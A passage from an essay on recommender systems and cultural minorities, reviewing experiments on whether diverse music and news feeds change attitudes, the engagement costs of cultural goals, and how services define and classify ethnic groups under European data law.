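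Two other studies involved children. Tu gave young students ten minutes of a Chinese music curriculum over ten weeks and found that it affected their attitudes towards Chinese people. Sousa and colleagues found that light-skinned Portuguese children stereotyped dark-skinned people less after hearing Cape Verdean songs together with Portuguese ones.

These results are the best evidence that shared listening could do what its supporters want, but the conditions differ from those on a streaming service. In Greitemeyer's experiments the message was in the lyrics, and most majority listeners would not understand lyrics in a minority language. Children who learn songs through a curriculum know whose music they are hearing, while streaming users may not even be told which country a singer comes from, and they can skip her songs.

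### An hour of electronic music

Porcaro and colleagues tested recommendations over a longer period, though with a musical genre instead of a culture. They recruited 110 people aged 18 to 42 from Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. For four weeks the participants did nothing new. Then, every weekday for four weeks, they listened to a three-minute mix of four tracks. Half of them heard a different kind of electronic music in each session, and the other half heard only trance. The participants completed a final questionnaire four weeks after the last session. The researchers analysed the answers of 94 participants.

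To measure openness, the researchers asked how often people would listen to an hour of electronic music, with five options from once a month to every day. Openness rose slightly by the end of the sessions. Answers given afterwards were higher than those given before in 54 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no change. Four weeks later the figure was 52 per cent, which could be due to chance. Hearing twenty styles instead of one made no significant difference.

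The experiment's 20 sessions added up to one hour of music. It could easily have missed a larger effect, because the typical participant was already willing to listen for an hour twice a week, which left little room for that willingness to grow. It could also have exaggerated a small effect, because everybody heard electronic music and there was no comparison group to show how answers change when people just fill in the same questionnaire six times.

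Variety did make people more curious. After a typical session, 15 people in the varied group chose to look at a playlist of the full tracks, compared with 9 in the trance group, although the varied group tended to like the music less. The varied group's ideas about the genre also changed. At the start, 79 per cent of them disagreed that electronic music mostly has acoustic instruments. Only about half disagreed after the sessions, and a similar share did a month later. The trance group's answers hardly changed. People may therefore remember what they learn about unfamiliar music for longer than they remain keen to hear it. If the same is true of a minority's music, exposure could correct the idea that it all sounds alike, even if it doesn't turn listeners into fans.

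The implicit test was less encouraging, as associations with electronic music moved towards neutral instead of becoming more positive, unlike the reactions to faces in Vuoskoski's study. Porcaro and colleagues suggest that genre names such as "vaporwave" meant little to many participants. They deliberately told participants nothing about the artists, so the experiment could not show whether listening changes how people feel about the musicians or their communities.

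People's willingness to listen also seems to matter. Some of the 14 listeners interviewed for *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) said recommendations had led them to enjoy classical or dance music they used to dislike. Another found certain genres "definitely awful" and did not want to hear them. Automatic recommendations may therefore have the least effect on the people whose attitudes a service's designers most want to change.

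### News feeds with more viewpoints

News recommenders are a more direct test, because a writer can use an article to describe a group's situation and argue its case. Dattawad and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence that diverse recommendations produce the democratic benefits people expect.

In *It ain't easy* (2025), Nicolas Mattis and colleagues tested the effects of a single session of news browsing. They divided 715 people among six versions of a news feed, which combined a low, medium or high level of minority voices with a low or high level of emotionally activating language. According to notes at snurb.info (2024) on a conference talk by Mattis, the participants were in the Netherlands. They used an experimental app to browse articles about a proposed transgender law, then voted on the law. The researchers measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome,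 tolerance of the outgroup and willingness to take part in politics. Differences between the feeds had very small effects at best, and the most diverse feeds may have left readers less satisfied.

An average effect near zero can occur when some readers become more tolerant and others less so, and Mattis told the conference that such effects might have cancelled out. The minority studied was also not an ethnic one. For his dissertation, *Nudging News Engagement* (Mattis, 2025), he ran a one-week field experiment that made environmental news more prominent. He concludes that such nudges can improve people's memory of the promoted news and that small effects may compound over time.

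Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, had people use a news app for five weeks and got a more hopeful result. The app combined articles from six Swiss news outlets and hid their sources. It showed one group articles from across the political spectrum, another group articles that matched their own politics, and a third group the newest articles first. The app estimated each article's politics from its readers' politics. Afterwards, people rated their agreement with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views". They report greater tolerance in the diverse group, especially among conservatives.

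In their statistical model, the diverse feed raised the answer by 1.4 points on a five-point scale for the most conservative reader. The estimated effect is smaller for more liberal readers, and for the most liberal reader it becomes a drop of 1.1 points. The headline figure therefore supports a claim only about the most conservative readers, not readers in general. It is also implausibly large, at about two standard deviations, or five times the benchmark for face-to-face contact.

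The likely reason is the small number of participants, with 28 people in the diverse group and 88 in the chronological group. The researchers did not ask the question before the experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also dropped most people who had used the app for less than three hours, leaving 151 of the 265 recruits. If the diverse feed annoyed intolerant readers enough to make them stop using it, those who remained would look more tolerant even if nobody had changed. Participants also did not notice any difference in diversity between the feeds. Heitz and colleagues think this may have prevented the hardening of opinions that Bail and colleagues found in an earlier study of exposure to opposing political views. If so, the feed's success depended on readers not noticing the added diversity, which makes it open to the objection to hidden nudges.

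### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia and Herzegovina

*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) measured feelings about ethnic groups, which none of these recommender experiments did. The study took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. The researchers chose the week in July 2019 around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when people discuss the war more than usual. Of the 353 participants who finished, 159 deactivated their Facebook accounts for the week and 194 kept using Facebook as normal.

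People who left Facebook for a week reported lower regard for other ethnic groups, by 0.24 standard deviations on an index that included warmth, social distance and willingness to cooperate. The researchers had expected the break to improve relations. Nearly all of the effect came from people in ethnically homogeneous towns, and leaving Facebook made no difference in mixed towns.

One explanation is that people who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family. In a town with a single ethnic group, they would have talked about the war with people from their own side, whereas Facebook might have shown them a post by someone from another group. The leading Facebook news pages are unlikely to have improved attitudes to other groups, because the researchers found that most of the pages' articles emphasised division. But the researchers had not planned the comparison between towns, and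 more people dropped out of the group that had to leave Facebook. People who use Facebook to spread hatred also probably did not volunteer for the study.

Later experiments give only limited support. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) found no overall effect in Cyprus. The pattern of worse effects in homogeneous surroundings reappeared only among people who took part in 2021. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) assigned 1,117 of 2,246 French Facebook users to leave the platform during the 2022 presidential election. This had almost no effect on the gap between their feelings towards citizens of Maghreb and African background and their feelings towards citizens without an immigrant background. Halfway through, little more than a third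 of those assigned to leave said they had not checked Facebook at all. Such low compliance would have weakened any effect, although some may have misunderstood the question.

Leaving Facebook removes friends' photographs, local groups, news and arguments all at once, so these experiments cannot show what a different ranking would do. They do suggest that a feed's effect depends on what it replaces. A few posts or songs from another group might matter to people who never meet its members but add little for people who live next door to them.

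### How far the results carry

Much of the research on hostility and social media concerns political parties, and its results may not hold for ethnic groups. People choose a party, so they may blame others more for belonging to the wrong one. Ašimović and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why contact seems less effective between parties than between ethnic groups. If so, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which found no effect on outgroup empathy, provides little evidence about ethnic relations. But randomised studies of contact have found weak results for ethnic prejudice, so ethnic attitudes may be no easier to change.

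The experiments also involved far less exposure than a real recommender could provide. Porcaro's participants with available listening records played about 18 tracks a day. If a service gave a tenth of those plays to a minority's music, each listener would hear roughly 640 such songs a year, compared with the 80 excerpts in the experiment. Openness faded after a month without sessions, but that may not matter much because a recommender can keep running. However, people may get used to promoted songs and start to skip them, and a short experiment can't show whether openness would keep growing or listeners would get bored.

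Size is another limit. With the usual threshold for significance, an experiment that compares groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

standard deviations. For the diverse and chronological groups in the Swiss experiment, $d$ is 0.6. For the Bosnian experiment it is 0.3, which is larger than the effect the researchers found. Adjusting for what people said beforehand can lower these figures somewhat. Yet an effect of 0.1 could be worth having if it reached a whole country, and only the French experiment came close to being able to detect one.

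### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing test would take place on a working music or video service in a society with a real ethnic divide, and would last at least a year. The service would randomly assign consenting majority users to one of four feeds:

- their ordinary recommendations;
- the same recommendations with a tenth of the places given to songs by minority musicians, without any explanation;
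- those same songs with a short note on the singer, the language and the community;
- an equal number of unfamiliar songs from a distant country.

The last feed would show whether any change came from the minority's music or from novelty. Comparing the two feeds of minority songs would show whether listeners need to know whose music they are hearing. Researchers should run a parallel trial with minority users and ask them whether they feel more at home in the country's cultural life.

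An independent survey organisation would ask participants about their feelings towards the minority before the trial, several times during it and six months after it ended. The survey should cover many subjects so that participants do not guess its purpose. It should also measure behaviour, such as whether participants donate part of their payment to a minority charity, because people may give tolerant answers to please the researchers. The service would record skips so that the researchers could distinguish a song that had no effect from one that nobody heard.

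An experiment would need about 1,570 people per feed to detect an effect of 0.1. Testing whether the effect differs between homogeneous and mixed towns would take about four times as many, if that difference were also 0.1. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest that future experiments include groups of friends, since people interact with each other on social media. Assigning whole friendship groups to the same feed would test whether people talk about the songs, but it would require still more participants. A large streaming company could recruit them, but few academic researchers could without its help.

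### Goals that do not depend on changing attitudes

Several of the goals for recommenders would still hold if exposure turned out not to change attitudes. A Sámi listener who can find Sámi songs on the first screen is better off even if her neighbours think no better of her. A minority musician's claim to a fair share of exposure rests on equal treatment, and the liberal case for telling Tom where the parties stand on the schools rests on his need to cast an informed vote. A public in Warner's sense depends on people having works in common, whether or not hearing them makes anyone more tolerant.

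Hall's argument depends partly on how people respond, because it requires the majority to know more about minorities. Porcaro's participants changed their beliefs about electronic music in a lasting way, which gives some reason to think that recommendations can teach people things. That knowledge may or may not lead the majority to treat minorities better. Nussbaum's argument and bridging depend much more directly on how people respond, so they would be weakened most if large experiments found no effect.

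If promoting minority songs made some majority listeners more hostile, a service whose only aim was better relations would have reason to stop. One that aimed at fair representation might change its labels, choose different songs or introduce them more slowly, but it could not simply remove them, because that would let the most hostile listeners decide how much of the minority's music everyone else hears.

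## What cultural goals cost in engagement and personalisation

A service that keeps promoting minority songs will sometimes play people a song they like less than the one it displaced. Listeners may then enjoy themselves less, and the company may lose listening time and advertising revenue. Either loss can occur without the other, and both can change over months as people come to like new music or tire of old favourites.

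### Weights and minimums

Streaming services already optimise for several things at once, such as engagement, retention and revenue, according to *A public service media perspective on the algorithmic amplification of cultural content*. To add a cultural aim, a service needs a rule for cases where the aims conflict. It can maximise a weighted sum,

$$E + \lambda S$$

where $E$ is the engagement it expects from a list, $S$ is the list's social value and $\lambda$ is how much engagement it will give up for one more unit of social value. Or it can maximise engagement while guaranteeing a minimum of social value:

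$$\max E \quad \text{subject to} \quad S \geq s_{\min}$$

In a hypothetical example, a streaming service builds a four-song playlist for a majority listener. Her chances of finishing each of the four best mainstream songs are 90, 85, 80 and 75 per cent. For the four best minority-language songs, they are 70, 50, 25 and 10 per cent. Engagement is the expected number of songs she finishes, and social value is the number of minority-language songs in the playlist. The table gives the playlist with the highest engagement for each number of minority-language songs.

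| Minority songs | Expected finished songs | Cost of the last minority song |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30 | – |
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.80 |

These five lists form the Pareto frontier, which means the service cannot improve any of them on one aim without making it worse on the other. With a weight of 0.4, the service includes two minority songs, because adding the second reduces the number of finished songs by 0.30 and adding a third would reduce it by 0.60. Requiring at least two minority songs produces the same list. The price of this requirement, as Revel and colleagues define the term, is 3.30/2.95, or 1.12.

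A real service may be below the frontier. Popularity bias could lead it to fill the fourth place with a mainstream song that she has only a 65 per cent chance of finishing. Replacing that song with the best minority song would then raise both engagement and social value.

The two rules can produce different results when there are several listeners. Suppose a second listener likes the same mainstream songs but has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing even the best minority song. Recommending that song to her would reduce the expected number of finished songs by 0.45. With a weight of 0.4, she therefore gets no minority songs and the first listener gets two, for a total loss of 0.35 finished songs. A minimum of one minority song each also places two, but the loss is 0.50. A weighted sum can thus give minority musicians a certain share of exposure with less loss of engagement, while a minimum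 suits people who want everyone to have some experience in common. The loss under a minimum can become very large if the catalogue has few minority songs that people enjoy, whereas a weight limits the loss from each song.

### Why choosing the weight is a moral decision

An experiment can show that including a second minority song reduces the number of finished songs by 0.30, but not whether the song is worth that loss. That depends on how much a singer's audience or a common culture matters compared with one listener's enjoyment, and the people who gain are not always the people who lose. A service that sets a minimum is also making this judgement. If it requires two minority songs but not three, it has decided that the second justifies losing 0.30 finished songs and that the third does not justify losing 0.60. Giving cultural goals a weight of zero is a judgement too, because it means that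 no cultural benefit justifies any loss of engagement.

If a company used its data to choose whichever weight kept the most subscribers, its goal would be retention, and it would promote minority culture only as far as doing so helped retention.

Users could also set the weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) lets them do this using Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which describes values found in many cultures and how they support or oppose one another. Software estimates how strongly each post expresses each value, users say how much each value should count, and the software ranks the posts accordingly. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected their values, and these differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds.

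This lets the person whose enjoyment is affected decide. But if a goal depends on what other people hear, somebody has to choose a weight or a minimum for the whole service.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Judges chose three of the rankers in a competition, and the organisers added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts in each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others. The final sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Of these, 2,729 were in a control group that saw each platform's usual ranking. The others each had one of these rankers:

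- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that Google software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and expressions of moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
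- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

The toxicity-reducing ranker used a weighted sum that subtracted half the persuasion and toxicity scores from the bridging score. Diverse Approval required at least 15 per cent of the posts to concern political or social issues. The researchers raised this minimum to 20 per cent for nine days in October.

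Stray and colleagues were mainly interested in affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other. Across all five rankers, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points from about 40, although that change on its own is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. They compare the narrowing with the long-term rise in American polarisation, which has averaged 0.6 points a year. Trust in people generally also rose slightly. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for it, or knowledge of the news, which even Add News did not improve.

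The table shows each ranker's effects. Polarisation and reported experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Facebook | Reddit | X | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* | −0.016 |
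| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 | −0.068* |

Stray and colleagues report that, across all the rankers combined, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X in the browser, so the changes were roughly 7, 11 and 11 per cent. Total time on the three platforms fell by about 2 per cent, which could be due to chance.

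The gain on X may be smaller than this. The combined figures are almost identical to those for the two rankers based on Google's software, whereas a simple average of all five rankers gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval, which comes closest to ranking by approval across groups, reduced time on X by about a sixth and had the smallest effect on polarisation. The experiment was too small to establish which ranker reduces polarisation most, but it gives no reason to assume that a platform can adopt this form of bridging without losing engagement.

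Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to do more good for society without hurting its business. The results from X support this for the ranker that moved toxic posts down, since polarisation fell and time on X rose. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that the alternative rankings were a relief, and that Facebook and Reddit had not become as infuriating.

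Users also reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. Answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people did not follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no real chance to test the rankers on users first, and that news about the other party may just be depressing. Mattis and colleagues found hints that readers of their most diverse news feeds were also less satisfied.

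### When enjoyment and benefit diverge

William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues built three feeds on the social network Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to them for eight weeks around the same election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of the most prolific posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed contained nearly 80 per cent more moral outrage after the election than the newest-first feed. Its users also came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party.

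The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. However, they rated the posts in their feed as slightly less enjoyable, according to a published summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. A company that scores only individual posts would miss the increase in overall enjoyment.

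Brady says in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that the team makes no claims about what content is good or bad and only makes feeds more representative. That is hard to reconcile with a ranker that also favours constructive posts over toxic ones. Ranking prolific posters lower is not neutral between cultures either, because a few enthusiasts may write most of the posts in a small language, and the rule would make their posts harder to find.

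An experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues found a sharper conflict between what people like and what helps them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes how 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, rated 72 short posts on six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on the topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose these posts at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, or by how much they were likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs.

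Posts that the reader's own side approved of produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, but readers rated them as more insightful. Ranking by approval from both sides increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics, and ranking by accuracy improved factual judgements. A company that asked only whether people found their feeds insightful would have concluded that both rankings made the feed worse. Whether these rankings leave a user worse off depends on whether she cares more about a pleasant feed or about being right. Someone choosing music does not have the same reason to accept a less enjoyable list, because a song cannot make her beliefs more accurate the way a post about an election can.

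### Random feeds on an Indian platform

Of the ways to diversify a feed, ending personalisation sacrifices the most engagement. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like Indian video and image platform with about 200 million users. The platform showed 2 million of them randomly chosen posts in their own language and kept the usual algorithm for a control group of 6 million. Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-speaking users over the first month, in early 2023. The study concentrates on abusive posts, especially attacks on India's Muslim minority, so it concerns a religious divide as well as a partisan one.

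Users with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer abusive posts, about 14 in the month instead of 19. They also spent 35 per cent less time on the platform, about 4.5 hours a month instead of nearly 7. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, similarly found that Americans engaged more with X when they used its algorithmic feed than when they saw posts in chronological order.

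The platform's loss of advertising revenue looks smaller than its loss of users' time. Kalra estimates that giving everybody random feeds would cost the platform about 4 million rupees (roughly $48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. The estimate covers only that month and depends on the number of posts people viewed, which fell by only 14 per cent.

The averages hide opposite effects on different users. The fifth of users who had previously seen the most abuse now saw about half as much. They viewed 23 per cent fewer posts overall and reported spending more time on other apps. The fifth who had seen the least abuse now saw about 13 abusive posts instead of 10, but did not view fewer posts overall. A Muslim user whose personalised feed had previously left out attacks on Muslims could be in this group, and the company would not be able to tell from her engagement that she was worse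 off.

Random feeds also did little to change what people wanted. Users shared 20 per cent fewer abusive posts, but were 18 per cent more likely to share one when they saw it. A later survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points.

Platforms would not normally need random feeds to pursue a cultural goal. The platform already mixes a few random posts into its feeds, partly to learn what people like. Kalra's simulations suggest that partial randomness can reduce the spread of abuse with less risk of driving users away. Interleaving promoted songs with a listener's own recommendations, as Ferraro and colleagues did with films, keeps even more of the personalisation.

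### How the cost changes over time

Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, has modelled how accurate recommendations can make people tire of what they like. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, explains that in this model a listener's enjoyment of a style rises with exposure, peaks and then declines. A recommender based only on immediate engagement can drop an unfamiliar style before she has had time to like it, and keep playing a favourite after she has started to get bored. Because it plays her little else, her choices then seem to confirm that the recommendations were right.

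An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the enjoyment a listener loses to diversity. A familiar style gives her 5 points of enjoyment in the first session and 0.4 less each time she hears it again. An unfamiliar style gives her 1 point the first time, then 2, 4, 6 and 6. One service plays only the familiar style, and another alternates between the two, starting with the familiar one.

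| Total enjoyment after | Familiar style only | Alternating styles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sessions | 17.6 | 12.6 |
| 7 sessions | 26.6 | 24.6 |
| 10 sessions | 32.0 | 40.0 |

A test that ended after four sessions would show that variety reduced enjoyment by more than a quarter, but after ten sessions variety has increased it by a quarter. The service with only the familiar style would not detect this gain, because even its tenth session gives her 1.4 points, more than she got from her first try at the other style.

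In Knight's simulations, moderate prediction error sometimes left listeners better off because it introduced variety, but too much left them worse off. A service could also add variety on purpose. The model is theoretical and does not measure how real subscribers behave. It also supports variety in general rather than minority culture in particular, since songs from a distant country could relieve boredom just as well.

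In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight suggests that human editors may persist with an unfamiliar work longer than an algorithm would. But editors have to be willing to persist with the right music, and Knight points out that mainstream gatekeepers ignored hip-hop for years after it began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s.

Companies have some commercial reason to look beyond immediate engagement. Salvador reports that a new podcast recommender, which Spotify tested on millions of users, increased listening outside their habits by up to 5.4 per cent and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3 per cent. Spotify has also tried to predict whether a listener will stay with a new podcast for two months. In simulations by Shashidhar and colleagues, minority listeners leave a service that serves them badly. If real listeners do the same, promoting their music may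 also keep customers whose departure a short test would not detect.

Losses in engagement can also persist or grow. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for their participants to adjust, because companies find that people usually take about three months to get used to a new ranking. If so, the drop in time spent on Facebook was not just a temporary reaction. But only some participants had the new feeds, so people writing posts had little reason to change what they wrote. If a whole platform adopted one of these rankers, people might write more posts that both parties could enjoy, which could reduce the loss. Musicians can respond to a cultural goal too, though making and releasing a song takes longer than writing a post.

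### Applying the results to minority culture

None of these experiments promoted music or films by cultural minorities, and apart from Kalra's they mostly concern American party politics. Republicans and Democrats are both large groups, so an average over all users reflects both reasonably well, but it can hide what happens to a small minority. If a new music ranking made 90 majority listeners each listen one minute less a day and 10 minority listeners each listen six minutes more, average listening would fall by 0.3 minutes a day, and a company that looked only at the average would miss the minority's gain.

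The Prosocial Ranking Challenge provides a little evidence about whether effects differ by ethnicity. Polarisation fell by the same amount among white participants and everyone else. Trust rose more among participants who were not white. Their reported experience also worsened somewhat more, although this difference could be due to chance. These figures combine several ethnic groups, and nobody designed the feeds with those groups in mind.

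Unfamiliar posts and songs may also reduce engagement by different amounts. People can scroll past an unwelcome post in a second, and they rarely want to read a good one 20 times. A song takes minutes, but the listener may come to love it by hearing it again, so the first skip is a weaker guide to its eventual effect on engagement.

Personalisation can affect whether people share an interest in culture. Lee and Johar (2026), in *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment*, ran eleven experiments involving platforms such as Spotify and TikTok. People with little attachment to music or short videos enjoyed content more when it seemed tailored to them, which made them more eager to discuss the subject. A service that recommended the same songs to everyone to create common experience might therefore make casual listeners less eager to talk about music, if those songs bored them.

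The engagement lost to a cultural goal also depends on how well the recommender predicts which minority songs a listener will finish. In the four-song playlist, including the best minority song reduces the expected number of finished songs by only 0.05. A recommender trained mostly on majority listening might instead pick the third-best minority song, which the listener has a 25 per cent chance of finishing, and the reduction would be 0.50. The company might then conclude that including minority music reduces engagement ten times as much as it really does. To measure the loss fairly, the company would first have to improve its predictions for that music or let people who know the music choose the songs.

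## Who defines cultural groups and speaks for them

Someone has to decide what counts as a minority's music and who knows it before those people can choose songs for a service. Most of the goals discussed so far depend on a list of groups and a way of assigning works or people to them, though the information required varies by goal.

| Aim | What the service has to classify |
|---|---|
| Commonality | Works |
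| A fair share of exposure for minority creators | Creators |
| Equally good recommendations for majority and minority | Users |
| Alternative voices in the news | People mentioned in articles |
| Bridging between cultural groups | Users, by name or from their votes |
| Justified representation | Nobody, because the groups come from approvals |

Suppose a German music service wants to support Kurdish music. It can promote Kurdish-language songs without classifying its listeners, but then it can't find out whether Kurdish listeners get worse recommendations than everyone else.

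### Where a list of groups can come from

The service could borrow official categories, which have some public authority and let it compare its figures with a census. But it would then miss groups the state does not record. German official statistics, for example, record citizenship and countries of family origin but not ethnicity. Kurds have no state of their own, so a Kurd whose parents came from Turkey counts as Turkish, and one whose parents came from Iraq as Iraqi.

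Official categories can also be too broad. Under its performance agreements for 2022 to 2026, the Dutch public broadcaster NPO must report each year what the public thinks of its portrayal of women, people with a disability and people with a "bicultural background". The last group includes Dutch people of Moroccan descent and those of Surinamese descent, so the overall figure might not change if the portrayal of one improved while the portrayal of the other got worse. Frisian speakers have their own language but usually no family history of migration, so this category probably excludes them.

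Labels based on place cause similar problems for works. In their music test, Ferraro and colleagues based most categories on artists' locations, such as the Middle East or West Africa. A Kurdish singer living in Berlin would probably fit none of them. For films, they used countries of production and added a single category for everything not in English, which put a French box-office hit among the neglected works.

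Letting people describe themselves avoids some of these mistakes. A listener can name several identities or none, and can change her answer when she leaves a community. But many people will not answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Musicians would also have a reason to claim a label if it got their music promoted.

Asking about interests is less intrusive than asking about identity. POPROX, an American research platform that sends personalised newsletters, asks readers to rate their interest in 14 news topics on a five-point scale. Its builders report in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) that they found no research papers on news recommenders that used declared interests, and no good evidence about the best way to ask for them. Their software compares articles with a short definition of each topic and subtracts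 a reader's predicted disinterest from her predicted interest. This works acceptably for people with narrow interests, but the builders doubt that a single numerical profile can represent someone with many. A listener who loves both Kurdish laments and German rap might be hard to represent for the same reason. Many people who are not Kurdish also enjoy Kurdish music, so a music service could not use declared interests to measure how well it treats Kurds.

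Clusters inferred from behaviour need no questionnaire and cover everybody, but they are unreliable for small groups. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 listeners belong to a minority, and software guesses membership correctly for 90 per cent of people in each group. It labels 90 minority listeners correctly and 90 majority listeners wrongly, so half of the people it labels as minority do not belong to the minority. If the minority had only ten members, 9 of the 108 people with the label would belong to it.

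Such errors can also hide unequal treatment. If recommendation quality is really 0.9 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority, the larger example gives

$$\text{measured minority quality} = \frac{90 \times 0.5 + 90 \times 0.9}{180} = 0.70$$

and about 0.90 for the supposed majority. The measured gap is 0.20, half the true one. The errors are unlikely to be random, either. Software that recognises Kurds by their Kurdish music will miss those who stopped playing it, perhaps because the service never offered them any they liked.

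Editors can make distinctions that the software misses. They can recognise a Kurdish song sung in Turkish, or tell a devotional piece from a pop song that borrows its melody. Giving them this power is not new. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform Educate Entertain...and Recommend* (2022) describes choosing a front page or filling a prime-time slot as acts of recommendation. Ferraro and colleagues prefer editors to statistical methods for finding under-represented categories, because those methods may pick out material whose promotion does nothing for cultural diversity. Recordings of rain, for example, might be under-represented without harm to any culture. But a listener who disagrees with an editor needs a way to object.

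### Ethnic origin in European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the information public. EU or national law can also permit processing for substantial public interests, research or statistics, with safeguards.

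A company cannot avoid the rule by inferring ethnicity instead of asking about it. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, such as a partner's name that indicates sexual orientation. In a case about Meta the following year, it applied the prohibition to records of visits to websites related to sensitive subjects. It added that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the information is correct and whether the company was trying to obtain it. Neither case concerned music, and people who play Kurdish songs are not necessarily Kurdish. But a service that created a cluster called "Kurdish listeners" would be in a much weaker legal position than one that only recorded that somebody had played a song.

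Strict rules on ethnic data are justified, because a leaked list of people who play Kurdish political songs could cause trouble for anyone on it who travels to Turkey. Yet the rules also make neglect harder to detect. A company can keep serving Kurds badly even if its recommender uses no ethnic data, and an audit would need that data to reveal the problem.

One way round this is to audit a sample. The service could invite listeners to join a panel, ask for explicit consent and have an independent body hold their answers and publish only group averages. Comparing 400 Kurdish panel members with 400 others would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, by the formula used earlier for experiments on attitudes. The panel would still miss people unwilling to state their ethnicity to anyone, so the organisers would need to recruit through several channels and compare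 the results.

Labels on artists are personal data too. A curator can justify labelling a singer as Kurdish if she has publicly called herself Kurdish in interviews, but not by guessing from her surname. Recording that a song is in Kurmanji, the most widely spoken Kurdish language, avoids most of this difficulty because it describes the song rather than the singer.

### The charge of essentialism

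Even accurate and lawful categories can misrepresent people. In *Multiculturalism Without Culture* (2007), the political theorist Anne Phillips criticises governments and others for treating cultures as fixed things that dictate what their members do. This is a form of essentialism, the belief that everyone in a group shares some defining nature. Phillips thinks that cultures are fluid, that members of minorities are as capable of making their own choices as anyone else, and that rights belong to individuals, not cultural groups. She also refuses to put a culture's supposed traditions ahead of the interests of its women.

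A recommender's labels can be essentialist, treating a culture as a fixed set of traits. If a service applies the label "Kurdish" only to laments and wedding dances, it excludes a Kurdish techno producer, and outsiders get the impression that Kurdish music is old and rural. Musicians who want promotion then have a reason to sound that way. The label would seem increasingly accurate, partly because the service had influenced what musicians made.

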